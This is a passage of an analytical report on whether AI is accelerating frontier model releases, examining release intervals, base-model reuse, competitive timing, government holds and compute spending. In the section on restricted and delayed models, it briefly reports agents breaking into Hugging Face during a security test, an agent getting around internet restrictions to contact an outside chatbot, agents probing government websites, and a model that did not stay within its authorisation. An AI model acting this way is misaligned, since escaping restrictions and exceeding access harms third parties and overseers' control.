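| Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 | – | Unknown | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | Inferred | Apparently larger than Opus |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | New, or an old one trained much further | Inferred | New tokenizer |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | – | Unknown | Opus 5.5 is cheaper and faster, which fits either case |
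| Gemini 3 Pro | New | Confirmed | Google says it is not a modified version of an earlier model |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro's | Inferred | A point release in the same series |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | – | Unknown | |

The argument that Mythos Preview came from a new pretraining run depends on its size. Post-training normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a larger model needs its own base model. Anthropic charges more for Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos, than for Opus. The higher price suggests a larger model but doesn't prove one, and it doesn't show whether the later Mythos and Fable versions reuse the Preview's base model.

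OpenAI's GPT line has had 11 versions from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the inferences in the table are right, between three and nine of those versions rest on a new full-scale pretraining run. That range is too wide to tell whether most of them do.

If the true number is three, the models with a new base are GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, released at intervals of 290 and 420 days. OpenAI would then have slowed down in bringing out new base models while its releases came faster, as DeepSeek did. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-6 Astra also had a new base. If it had one, the latest interval would be only 133 days, and the trend would reverse to a sharp acceleration.

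### Fast Company's count

In a September 2026 article for the business magazine Fast Company, Mark Sullivan tried to separate new models from reworked ones. Sullivan (2026) found that Anthropic's average gap between flagships fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. But the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed at either company. He argues that the pace of launches is a poor guide to progress because a lab that finishes one major model can turn it into a set of cheaper or more specialised ones.

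OpenAI's figure of 51 days matches the average of the gaps before GPT-5.6 (77 days), GPT-6 Astra (56 days) and the joint launch of GPT-6 Sol and Luna (19 days). But Sol and Luna are the kind of release that Sullivan calls repackaging. Without them, the average is 66.5 days, and OpenAI's slowdown looks much larger.

By the same measure, Anthropic's 26-day interval implies four launches in the 105 days from Fable 5 to Opus 5.5. The Opus and Fable lines had only three, which would give an interval of 35 days, so the count probably includes a model from a cheaper tier. 凤凰网 presented the same fall from 46 days to 26 as clear proof that Anthropic was speeding up, and attributed the speedup to Claude's growing share of the company's research. But its three example launches, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, came 57 and 60 days apart.

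Sullivan's finding about "wholly new" models is harder to check, because he doesn't define the term. His example is Grok 4.7, which he describes as a new flagship with new performance and capabilities, not an improved version of an earlier model. He evidently counts some point releases as wholly new, and he doesn't mention pretraining.

Few models can count as wholly new flagships under any definition. If OpenAI's only ones in 2026 were GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the year had one interval between them. One interval can't show a change in pace, so Sullivan's "hardly changed" must depend on a comparison with a model from 2025. His general point about repackaging is sound, but his claim about wholly new flagships covers too few releases to show that the underlying pace stayed the same.

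### AI may be speeding up post-training itself

All of this weakens the argument from release dates, but AI could still be speeding up releases through post-training, which depends so heavily on labour that AI ought to help most there. A lab whose agents sped up post-training would release more versions of each base model, so its release record would look like DeepSeek's or OpenAI's, with short intervals between versions and long ones between base models.

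AI could plausibly take over much of the work of post-training. According to Epoch AI, the main obstacles to scaling it up include designing and collecting data, running experiments, and building environments in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. Agents can write practice tasks and the code that scores them. They can also run repeated trials with different settings, like those that filled the nine days for Olmo 3. Sullivan reports that labs already use models to generate training data and to improve the software that manages training.

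DeepSeek documents one clear case of an AI system doing development work that people used to do. Some tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no simple automatic check, so developers used to need large numbers of human ratings to train a separate model that scored the answers. While preparing V4 for release, DeepSeek had the model itself do the grading against written criteria, and trained it to grade better as it went along. DeepSeek reports good results with only a small set of human annotations, but doesn't say how many days this saved.

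The reply shows that a series of post-training releases is compatible with AI-accelerated development. But the series isn't evidence for it, since a lab that merely reused its base models more often would produce the same release dates. A lab that needed less and less time to get the same improvement out of one base model would be evidence. OpenAI's four releases after GPT-5, up to GPT-5.4, don't show this, because neither their intervals nor their gains on Epoch AI's index followed a steady trend. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these models share a base, either.

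People also made large gains from post-training before AI could help much. Willison says coding agents became good only in November 2025, but OpenAI had already turned GPT-4o into o1 by the end of 2024. That step produced OpenAI's fastest progress on the index in the period up to GPT-6 Astra.

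## Who decides when a finished model comes out, and how long does it wait?

After a model finishes training, the company decides when to release it, and in 2026 the US government sometimes influenced that decision. Rivals, customers and investors give companies reasons to release early, while safety tests, fear of misuse and government orders can delay a release. Any of these can change the time between two releases without changing how quickly companies build the models.

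### Launching against rivals

S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes a flurry of launches that began with Google's Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and continued with Claude Opus 4.5, six days later, and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after Altman sent staff his "code red" memo on 1 December. Nobody can train and test a frontier model in six or ten days, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have had their models nearly ready when Google launched.

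Accounts differ on whether the memo changed GPT-5.2's release date. Tom Warren (2025) reported in The Verge that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in December and brought it forward because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters at the launch that the extra resources had helped, but that "code red" wasn't why the model came out that week.

Even if Warren is right, moving GPT-5.2's launch can explain one short gap between OpenAI's releases but not a lasting fall in the average. GPT-5.3-Codex came out 84 days after GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.2 in between. A later date for GPT-5.2 would have lengthened the first gap and shortened the second, but the average would still have been 42 days.

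On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. Two companies are very unlikely to finish months of work that close together by chance, so at least one of them probably had a finished model and chose when to release it. On 22 September, they again released models on the same day, Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol and Luna from OpenAI. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, described OpenAI's launch as a response, which was possible only if OpenAI already had both models ready.

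Both companies had more releases waiting. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's Mike Krieger promised Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within weeks. Altman, preparing for OpenAI's developer conference the following week, said it was the first time he could remember the company having too much to launch at such an event. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in the week of the conference. Companies choose conference dates well in advance, so the date of a launch timed for one is weak evidence of when the model was finished.

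The clearest cluster of releases came in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Altman told CNBC that all the labs were updating their models faster, according to a Chinese account of the interview by IT之家. He attributed the recent rush partly to people returning from summer holidays.

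Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that the timing was no coincidence. He said the developers are competing for a share of their customers' budgets, and each wants to show that it innovates at least as fast as the others. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the financial start-up Farsight, agreed. He suggested that companies might learn of a rival's plans from rumours, which spread quickly in the industry, or from how much cloud computing power is available, since they all compete for capacity from the same few suppliers. But neither man works at any of the four labs, and neither named a launch whose date had changed. Holidays and rivalry could both have played a part.

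Models were already coming out in clusters like this one before the release cadence sped up. Goldman (2024) noted in *Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI heats up* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only a month after GPT-4o, and that AI companies struggled to stay ahead for more than a few weeks. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, expected the rapid updates to continue. That September, Fortune (2024) reported new models from Google, Meta, OpenAI and the research institute AI2 within several days, and called such weeks almost humdrum. Yet OpenAI's own releases of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were 189 days apart. The labs were already racing each other in 2024, so competition explains the shorter intervals of 2026 only if it became fiercer or the labs became better able to respond to it.

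Competition can also change how good a model has to be before a lab releases it. In 2024, Scale, which supplies training data to AI developers, said the leading labs waited for a significant jump in performance, so major releases often came six to nine months apart. It expected that to continue for another year. A lab that stops waiting for a large jump can release smaller improvements at shorter intervals indefinitely. OpenAI's releases since GPT-5 have made smaller gains on Epoch AI's index, which is consistent with such a change in policy.

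### Customers who switch and investors who watch

Labs have good reason to fear losing customers between releases. Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, which connects developers' software to models from many labs. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article, reports November 2026 data from the gateway showing that a new model reaches its peak use within about four weeks and has a half-life of about six weeks. OpenAI's median interval between releases in 2026 was eight weeks, so many customers on the gateway had typically left its latest model by the time the next one came out.

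Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that more than half of all requests to language models went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. Within a month of a model's peak, three quarters of the teams using it had moved to another. Of the teams that switched, four in five chose a newer model and six in ten went to a different lab. So at least 40% of them did both, which is the kind of loss a lab would most want to prevent by releasing a new model of its own.

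These figures come from a service designed to make switching easy, as Clubic points out. Other customers switch much more slowly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), based on software the company monitors, found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in March 2026, almost two years after its release. Evidently, many businesses keep a model that works, and a new release every two months does little to make them switch.

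The Vercel data also don't show whether fast switching causes frequent releases or follows from them. Developers can only move to a new model once it comes out, so more frequent releases would shorten the half-life even if customers were no more willing to switch than before. Each probably reinforces the other. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, found that the average frontier model keeps the lead for 41 days, and that even the most successful models retain only about 40% of their early customers after five months.

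Frequent releases haven't always protected a lab's market share. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Anthropic took 64% of the money spent through Vercel's gateway in August 2026, and at least 61% in every month since December. By the November report, its share had fallen to about 32%, even though Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September. OpenAI's share had risen from about 9% in December to 15%, so most of what Anthropic lost went to other developers.

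Business customers outside the gateway also want to be able to switch. In spring 2026, several told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to any model (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in June that "the leaderboards keep changing every quarter" (Shilovsky, *New AI era defined by agents, rising costs and maturity gaps*, 2026).

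Chandrasekaran told Sullivan that labs time their releases to defend market share, win business customers or shape what investors expect, so the dates depend on more than the speed of innovation. Frequent releases let a lab show that it develops quickly and that its models give more performance for the price. Arnal Dayaratna, who covers software development at IDC, another research firm, questioned whether the labs were seeing any effect yet from AI systems that truly improve themselves. He attributed faster releases to a better understanding of what customers want and to pressure from developers of open models, which anyone can download and run.

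Both explanations are plausible, but neither analyst has published evidence from inside a lab. The explanations are also better at showing why a lab would want to release models more often than how it manages to. A company that learns what its customers want still has to build it, and AI tools could help it do that. Market pressure and AI-accelerated development could therefore both contribute to faster releases.

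Investors matter because OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public within a year. Private investors valued each company at close to a trillion dollars in September, according to IT之家. Harrison Rolfes of the data firm PitchBook told Sullivan that before listing, each company must prove that its spending on computing and research can produce repeated advances rather than a single success. Steady releases would help show this. Rolfes also asked whether faster releases bring lasting revenue and profit or merely shorten each model's useful life while costs stay high.

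Neither company is documented to have moved a launch to please investors. In April, Axios cited reports that Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disagreed about when to go public, and that OpenAI had missed internal targets for revenue and users. These reports show financial pressure at the time of GPT-5.5, but don't connect it to the launch date. Google, whose parent company has been public for years, released its strongest models less often in 2026 than the other two. This fits the idea that companies preparing to go public release more often, though the three labs differ in many other ways.

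### Restricted, delayed and shelved models

Safety concerns can delay a public release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the first model of that class that ordinary customers could buy, came out 63 days later. In a timeline of public releases, the capability therefore appears at least two months after Anthropic had it.

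In June, the US government began to delay releases. Multiple outlets reported on 25 June that the White House had told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* attributes the delay to the same concerns about cyberattacks that had blocked the deployment of Fable earlier that month. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* says the only important question about new models at the time was whether the administration would let people use them.

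OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, two weeks after those reports. If it had done so on 25 June, GPT-5.6 would have come out 63 days after GPT-5.5 instead of 77, and GPT-6 Astra would have followed 70 days later instead of 56. The hold makes OpenAI's releases look slower before GPT-5.6 and faster after it.

OpenAI itself chose to delay part of GPT-6 Astra's release. On 7 August, according to Reuters, the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its safety policy, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 3 September it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised wider access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. Tauschek and Wong (2026),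 in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup*, found similarly tighter controls on that week's Anthropic and Google releases.

The staged release delayed most customers very little. Astra was on Vercel's gateway on 3 September, and two days later it accounted for a third of the money spent there on OpenAI's models. Most customers waited much longer for some of the model's abilities than for the model itself.

The labs also interrupted training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported on 18 August. It did not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, as it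 explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 6 September, three days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns", as Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* reports. A second interruption followed later that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

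OpenAI still kept releasing models. GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September, two days after the agent's escape, and GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, within days of the announced pause. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* noted that talk of slowing down had not stopped either company from launching. Judging by launches, late September would look like one of OpenAI's fastest periods, although the company had just interrupted training of its best models. Work lost in a pause affects later releases, perhaps including GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

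Shelved models don't appear in the release record. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Reuters. Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, so some of the 236 days before Gemini 4 Argon presumably went into a model that customers never received. In both cases, the public release dates make the lab look less productive than it was.

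### How long do models wait?

Labs rarely say when they finished training a model, so the lag before release is known for very few models. The best example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) says that the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months earlier, and that OpenAI had tested and adjusted it since then. Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and also held it back until March 2023, according to Billy Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* (Time, 2024).

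For later models, there is usually only a date by which the public knew that the model existed.

| Model | Earliest known date | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended in August 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | 195–225 |
| o3 | OpenAI presented results on 20 Dec 2024 | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Press reported the government's hold on 25 Jun 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 14 |
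| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discussed its cyber risk on 7 Aug 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google announced it on 30 Sep 2026 | 13 Oct 2026 | 13 |

Only GPT-4's figure measures the actual release lag. GPT-5.6 and Argon may have been finished long before anyone outside heard of them, so their lags could be much longer than those in the table. OpenAI may still have been training Astra after 7 August, and it changed o3 between presenting it in December and releasing it, so the lags for those two could be shorter. The table therefore can't show a steady decline. Long waits haven't disappeared either, since Anthropic had three finished models still unreleased in early November 2026.

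There is better evidence that OpenAI cut the time for safety testing between 2023 and 2025. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, but some had less than a week for o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

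OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made the process more efficient. If so, some of the time saved could come from software, including AI, doing work that people used to do, and a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. But a test that needs two months to find a problem can't find it in a week, however efficient the process is.

The o3 case also shows that release lag can be much longer than the time testers get. OpenAI presented the model 117 days before releasing it, but some testers had less than a week to test it. The company spent the rest of that time changing the model or doing other work.

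There is no comparable evidence of further cuts in 2026. Outside checks became more important that year. The government held back GPT-5.6, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, but neither case shows how many days the testers had. A company can also give testers more time without delaying the launch by letting them start during training.

### Why a shrinking lag misleads

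Suppose a lab finishes a model every 90 days throughout, and the release lag falls from 210 days to 30 over four releases.

| Model | Finished on day | Lag in days | Released on day | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 210 | 210 | – |
| B | 90 | 165 | 255 | 45 |
| C | 180 | 120 | 300 | 45 |
| D | 270 | 75 | 345 | 45 |
| E | 360 | 30 | 390 | 45 |
| F | 450 | 30 | 480 | 90 |
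| G | 540 | 30 | 570 | 90 |

From model A to model E, the lab releases a model every 45 days and seems to work twice as fast as it does. Each model takes as long to develop as the last, but waits 45 days less before going on sale. Once the lag stops falling, the interval returns to 90 days, and the lab seems to have slowed by half. In general,

interval between releases = interval between finished models + change in the lag.

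A constant lag between finishing a model and releasing it doesn't change the intervals between releases, even if the lag is short. A growing lag makes them longer, so a lab that finishes a model every 60 days will release one every 75 days if each waits 15 days longer than the one before. Because a lag can't fall below zero, a lab that starts with a lag of 210 days can save at most 210 days in total by shortening it, however many models it releases.

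Given that limit, a falling lag can't explain most of the speedup in OpenAI's releases, which came 219 days apart on average from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 56 days apart from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Suppose, as an extreme case, that GPT-5 had still waited 210 days and Astra had not waited at all. The falling lag would then have shortened the seven gaps between GPT-5 and Astra by an average of 30 days each, and OpenAI would have been finishing a model every 86 days.

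The reports on testing suggest that the lag fell earlier, which would hide part of the recent speedup instead of exaggerating it. If the lag dropped from 210 days to 30 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI was finishing models about 264 days apart in that period, more slowly than its release dates imply. The jump to one model every 56 days would then be a factor of 4.7 instead of 3.9. A shrinking lag is therefore a poor explanation for the short intervals since late 2025, although much of the increase may still come from smaller steps between models and reused base models.

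The lag could instead help explain why OpenAI's average interval grew from 44 days in the first half of its 2026 releases to 69 in the second. If OpenAI kept finishing models every 44 days, GPT-6.2 Astra must have waited 75 days longer than GPT-5.5 did, which is a lot to assume. But GPT-6.1 Astra was far enough along for OpenAI to plan its launch. If it counts as finished, the average falls to 52 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra need only have waited about a month longer than GPT-5.5 for the pace to have stayed the same. OpenAI hasn't published the dates that would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra waited that much longer.

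## Could more money and computing power explain the faster pace?

With a bigger budget, a lab can build models sooner or build several at once, even if its staff get no help from AI, whereas launch decisions affect only the release date of a finished model. Spending on AI grew enormously between 2023 and 2026, so money could explain much of the faster pace.

### What a lab can buy with a bigger budget

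More chips can finish a training run of fixed size sooner. DeepSeek-V3's 54 days of pretraining on 2,048 chips would become 27 days at best on 4,096. The actual reduction would be smaller, because the chips must constantly exchange results and a larger cluster has more parts that can fail. But labs rarely keep the size of a run fixed. A lab that doubles both its chips and the amount of calculation gets a better model after the same 54 days, and its release dates don't change.

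Money also pays for a second team with its own chips. If each team takes 120 days per model and the second starts 60 days after the first, the lab can release a model every 60 days without either team working faster.

| Day | Release | Team | Days since the lab's previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Model 1 | A | – |
| 180 | Model 2 | B | 60 |
| 240 | Model 3 | A | 60 |
| 300 | Model 4 | B | 60 |

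A lab with two teams that start 60 days apart can release a model every 60 days, even if each model takes 120 days to develop. A third team would cut the interval to 40 days. Release dates alone therefore don't show whether a lab has added a second team or has one team that halved its development time. But team A starts model 3 on day 120, when model 2 is only half finished, so it can't build on the finished model 2. For this reason, adding the second team probably won't fully double the lab's yearly progress.

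The largest labs have enough chips to train several large models at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A lab with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

A bigger budget can also let a team settle design choices earlier. If the team has 12 ideas to test and each test takes five days, it needs 30 days with enough chips for two tests at a time, but only 10 days with enough for six. This works only if the tests are independent. If each test depends on the result of the one before, the 12 tests take 60 days on any budget.

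Labs seem to spend most of their research computing on this kind of exploration. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending with the spending that two Chinese developers disclosed when they listed on the stock exchange. A final training run here means all the pretraining and post-training that went into a released model.

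| Developer | Period | Spending on research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate chip prices and how efficiently each run used its chips. The shares also measure spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

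If OpenAI still divides its budget this way, it could double the chips for every final training run by spending about a tenth more on research computing. Getting those chips in one place at the same time would be harder than paying for them. Most extra research money probably goes into experiments, where it can help the lab find a good design sooner or explore more designs in the same time.

### How much the inputs have grown

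Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft own most of the data centres that the American labs use. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that the four spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. After the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported that they had spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans, and by October the four expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion.

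These totals overstate what goes into frontier models. More than a third of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

OpenAI's own computing power is a better guide. It rose from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. But about half of it served customers in 2025. OpenAI's spending on research computing grew more slowly, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

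Individual data centres have grown too. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. All of OpenAI's computing drew about 200 megawatts at the end of 2023.

Investors pay for much of this growth. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion of new investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). It has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

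Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*). In the third quarter, $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn an operating profit into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Not all of the extra money bought extra chips, because, according to Todd, the price of computing rose by 30% over four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% a year.

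Both companies have also hired quickly. Anthropic had more than five times as many employees at the end of September 2026 as at the end of 2024, about 5,300 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters couldn't verify (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). Many of these people work in sales and other jobs that don't affect how long a model takes to build.

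The effects of money and AI's help are also hard to separate, because a lab must pay for the chips that run its agents. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that since April 2026, the Claude usage of Anthropic's staff has been worth more each month than their pay, excluding shares. This values Claude at customer prices, which may be well above what it costs Anthropic to run. Even so, part of the computing budget now buys AI labour, and any time this saves is due to both money and AI.

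### Do the spending and the release dates line up?

OpenAI's computing power nearly quadrupled during 2024, but its GPT releases that year and early the next came 189 and 290 days apart. The intervals fell abruptly at the end of 2025, then grew again during 2026, although the company planned to triple its computing budget that year. New chips take months to affect a release, so release intervals needn't track computing power exactly. Still, steady growth in computing doesn't explain a sudden drop followed by a partial reversal, and neither would steady growth in AI's help with development.

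Release intervals also shrank by much less than computing power grew. If they had shrunk in proportion, a 17-fold increase in computing power would have cut a 189-day gap to 11 days. OpenAI evidently used most of its new capacity for other things, such as serving customers and building better models.

Money may therefore have done more for the quality of the models than for their release dates. Todd's estimates allow a rough comparison with AI's help. He puts the gain in researchers' productivity from AI in spring 2026 at about 1.6 times, but thinks this speeds up overall progress only about 1.2 times, because progress also needs computing power. A simple formula gives the same result:

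speed of progress = labour^0.4 × computing power^0.6

Under the formula, making labour 1.6 times as productive makes progress about 1.2 times as fast. If OpenAI's research computing grew as much as its spending did in 2025, by 1.8 times, progress would become about 1.4 times as fast. On these figures, one year's growth in research computing sped up progress about twice as much as AI's help did. The formula roughly agrees with an Anthropic estimate, which Todd cites, that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the speed of progress (the formula gives 1.7 times).

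Nobody has measured the two exponents, though, and the formula leaves out the possibility that progress gets harder. If each further point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes more computing power than the last, labs have needed much of the extra money just to keep the index rising at a steady rate.

Higher spending may also explain the jump to Mythos Preview. Todd takes its price, about five times that of Opus, as a sign that the model is about five times larger. If so, Anthropic may have achieved gains earlier than it otherwise would have by increasing its training budget at a rate it can't sustain.

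### Meta and Google: large budgets, fewer releases

If money and computing power alone explained the faster pace, labs with similar computing power should release models about equally often. The computing figures below are Epoch AI's estimates in H100 equivalents, and the intervals between releases come from the table of release dates.

| Lab | Computing power, Dec 2025 | 90% range | Median interval in 2026, in days |
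|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 56 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 93 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 60 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | – |

Google probably had more computing power than Anthropic but released its flagships less often. Meta's pace is even harder to explain by money. Meta spent about $72 billion on capital investments in 2025 but released no new flagship between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Anthropic probably didn't have much more computing power than Meta, yet it released Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 in that time.

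Meta's gap shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee frequent releases. It is weaker evidence that money makes no difference, because much of the $72 billion could not have helped Meta release a flagship model in 2025. Meta also needs chips to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram, and data centres take years to complete. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will not begin leasing two large projects in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029.

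Meta also changed who ran its AI work. Axios described Muse Spark as the company's first model under Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired in 2025. A lab that reorganises its research can easily lose months, whatever its budget. After Muse Spark, Meta sped up, releasing version 1.1 in July and version 1.3 in early September. Money may well have helped, but only after Meta had a team and a model to build on.

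### Chinese labs: small budgets, frequent releases

OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on research computing in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025, but the two released flagship models about equally often in 2026. Both budgets have changed since those periods, and Z.ai raised money on the stock exchange in January 2026. Still, a lab evidently doesn't need to spend billions to release a new model every two months.

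US chip restrictions have also hindered Chinese firms less than they might seem to. The rules forbid companies to sell the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms, but these firms can still use such chips remotely, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* explains. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud providers, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its research computing too.

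A shortage of chips can push a lab to find more efficient methods. Epoch AI gives two examples from DeepSeek: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computing power. Labs with small training runs can also take more risks, because they lose less when a run fails. But a lab needs a lot of computing power to find out whether a new method still works at large scale, so richer labs also have an advantage in developing methods.

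The Chinese labs also save money by following the leading labs. They can read those labs' papers, study how their models behave, or learn from a launch that something is possible. They can also train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. The evidence against Z.ai is much weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

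Anthropic estimates that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Those customers probably include other labs that train on Claude's answers. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was $33 billion, so that share would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Nobody has published how much of it came from rival labs, but a tenth would roughly equal what Z.ai spent on research computing in a year.

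If followers can skip much of the exploration, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to 12.2%, though Denain and Wu consider that too low because they couldn't also remove the cost of video research from the total. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has large uncertainties.

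The Chinese record is therefore weak evidence of how fast a leading lab could move on a small budget, since the leader has to pay for the experiments that show everyone else what works. Followers aren't always fast, either. DeepSeek, which has published some of the most efficient methods, took more than 200 days between its main V models. Followers may also release models faster partly because the leaders do, since each new American model gives them something new to copy and a reason to update their own.

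## What do measurements inside the labs say about AI's share?

Release dates, benchmark scores and budgets can show that a lab has sped up, but separating AI's contribution from everything else requires internal data. The most direct evidence so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which the nonprofit METR published on 5 November 2026.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied the scores of unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

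### A doubling, with a wide margin

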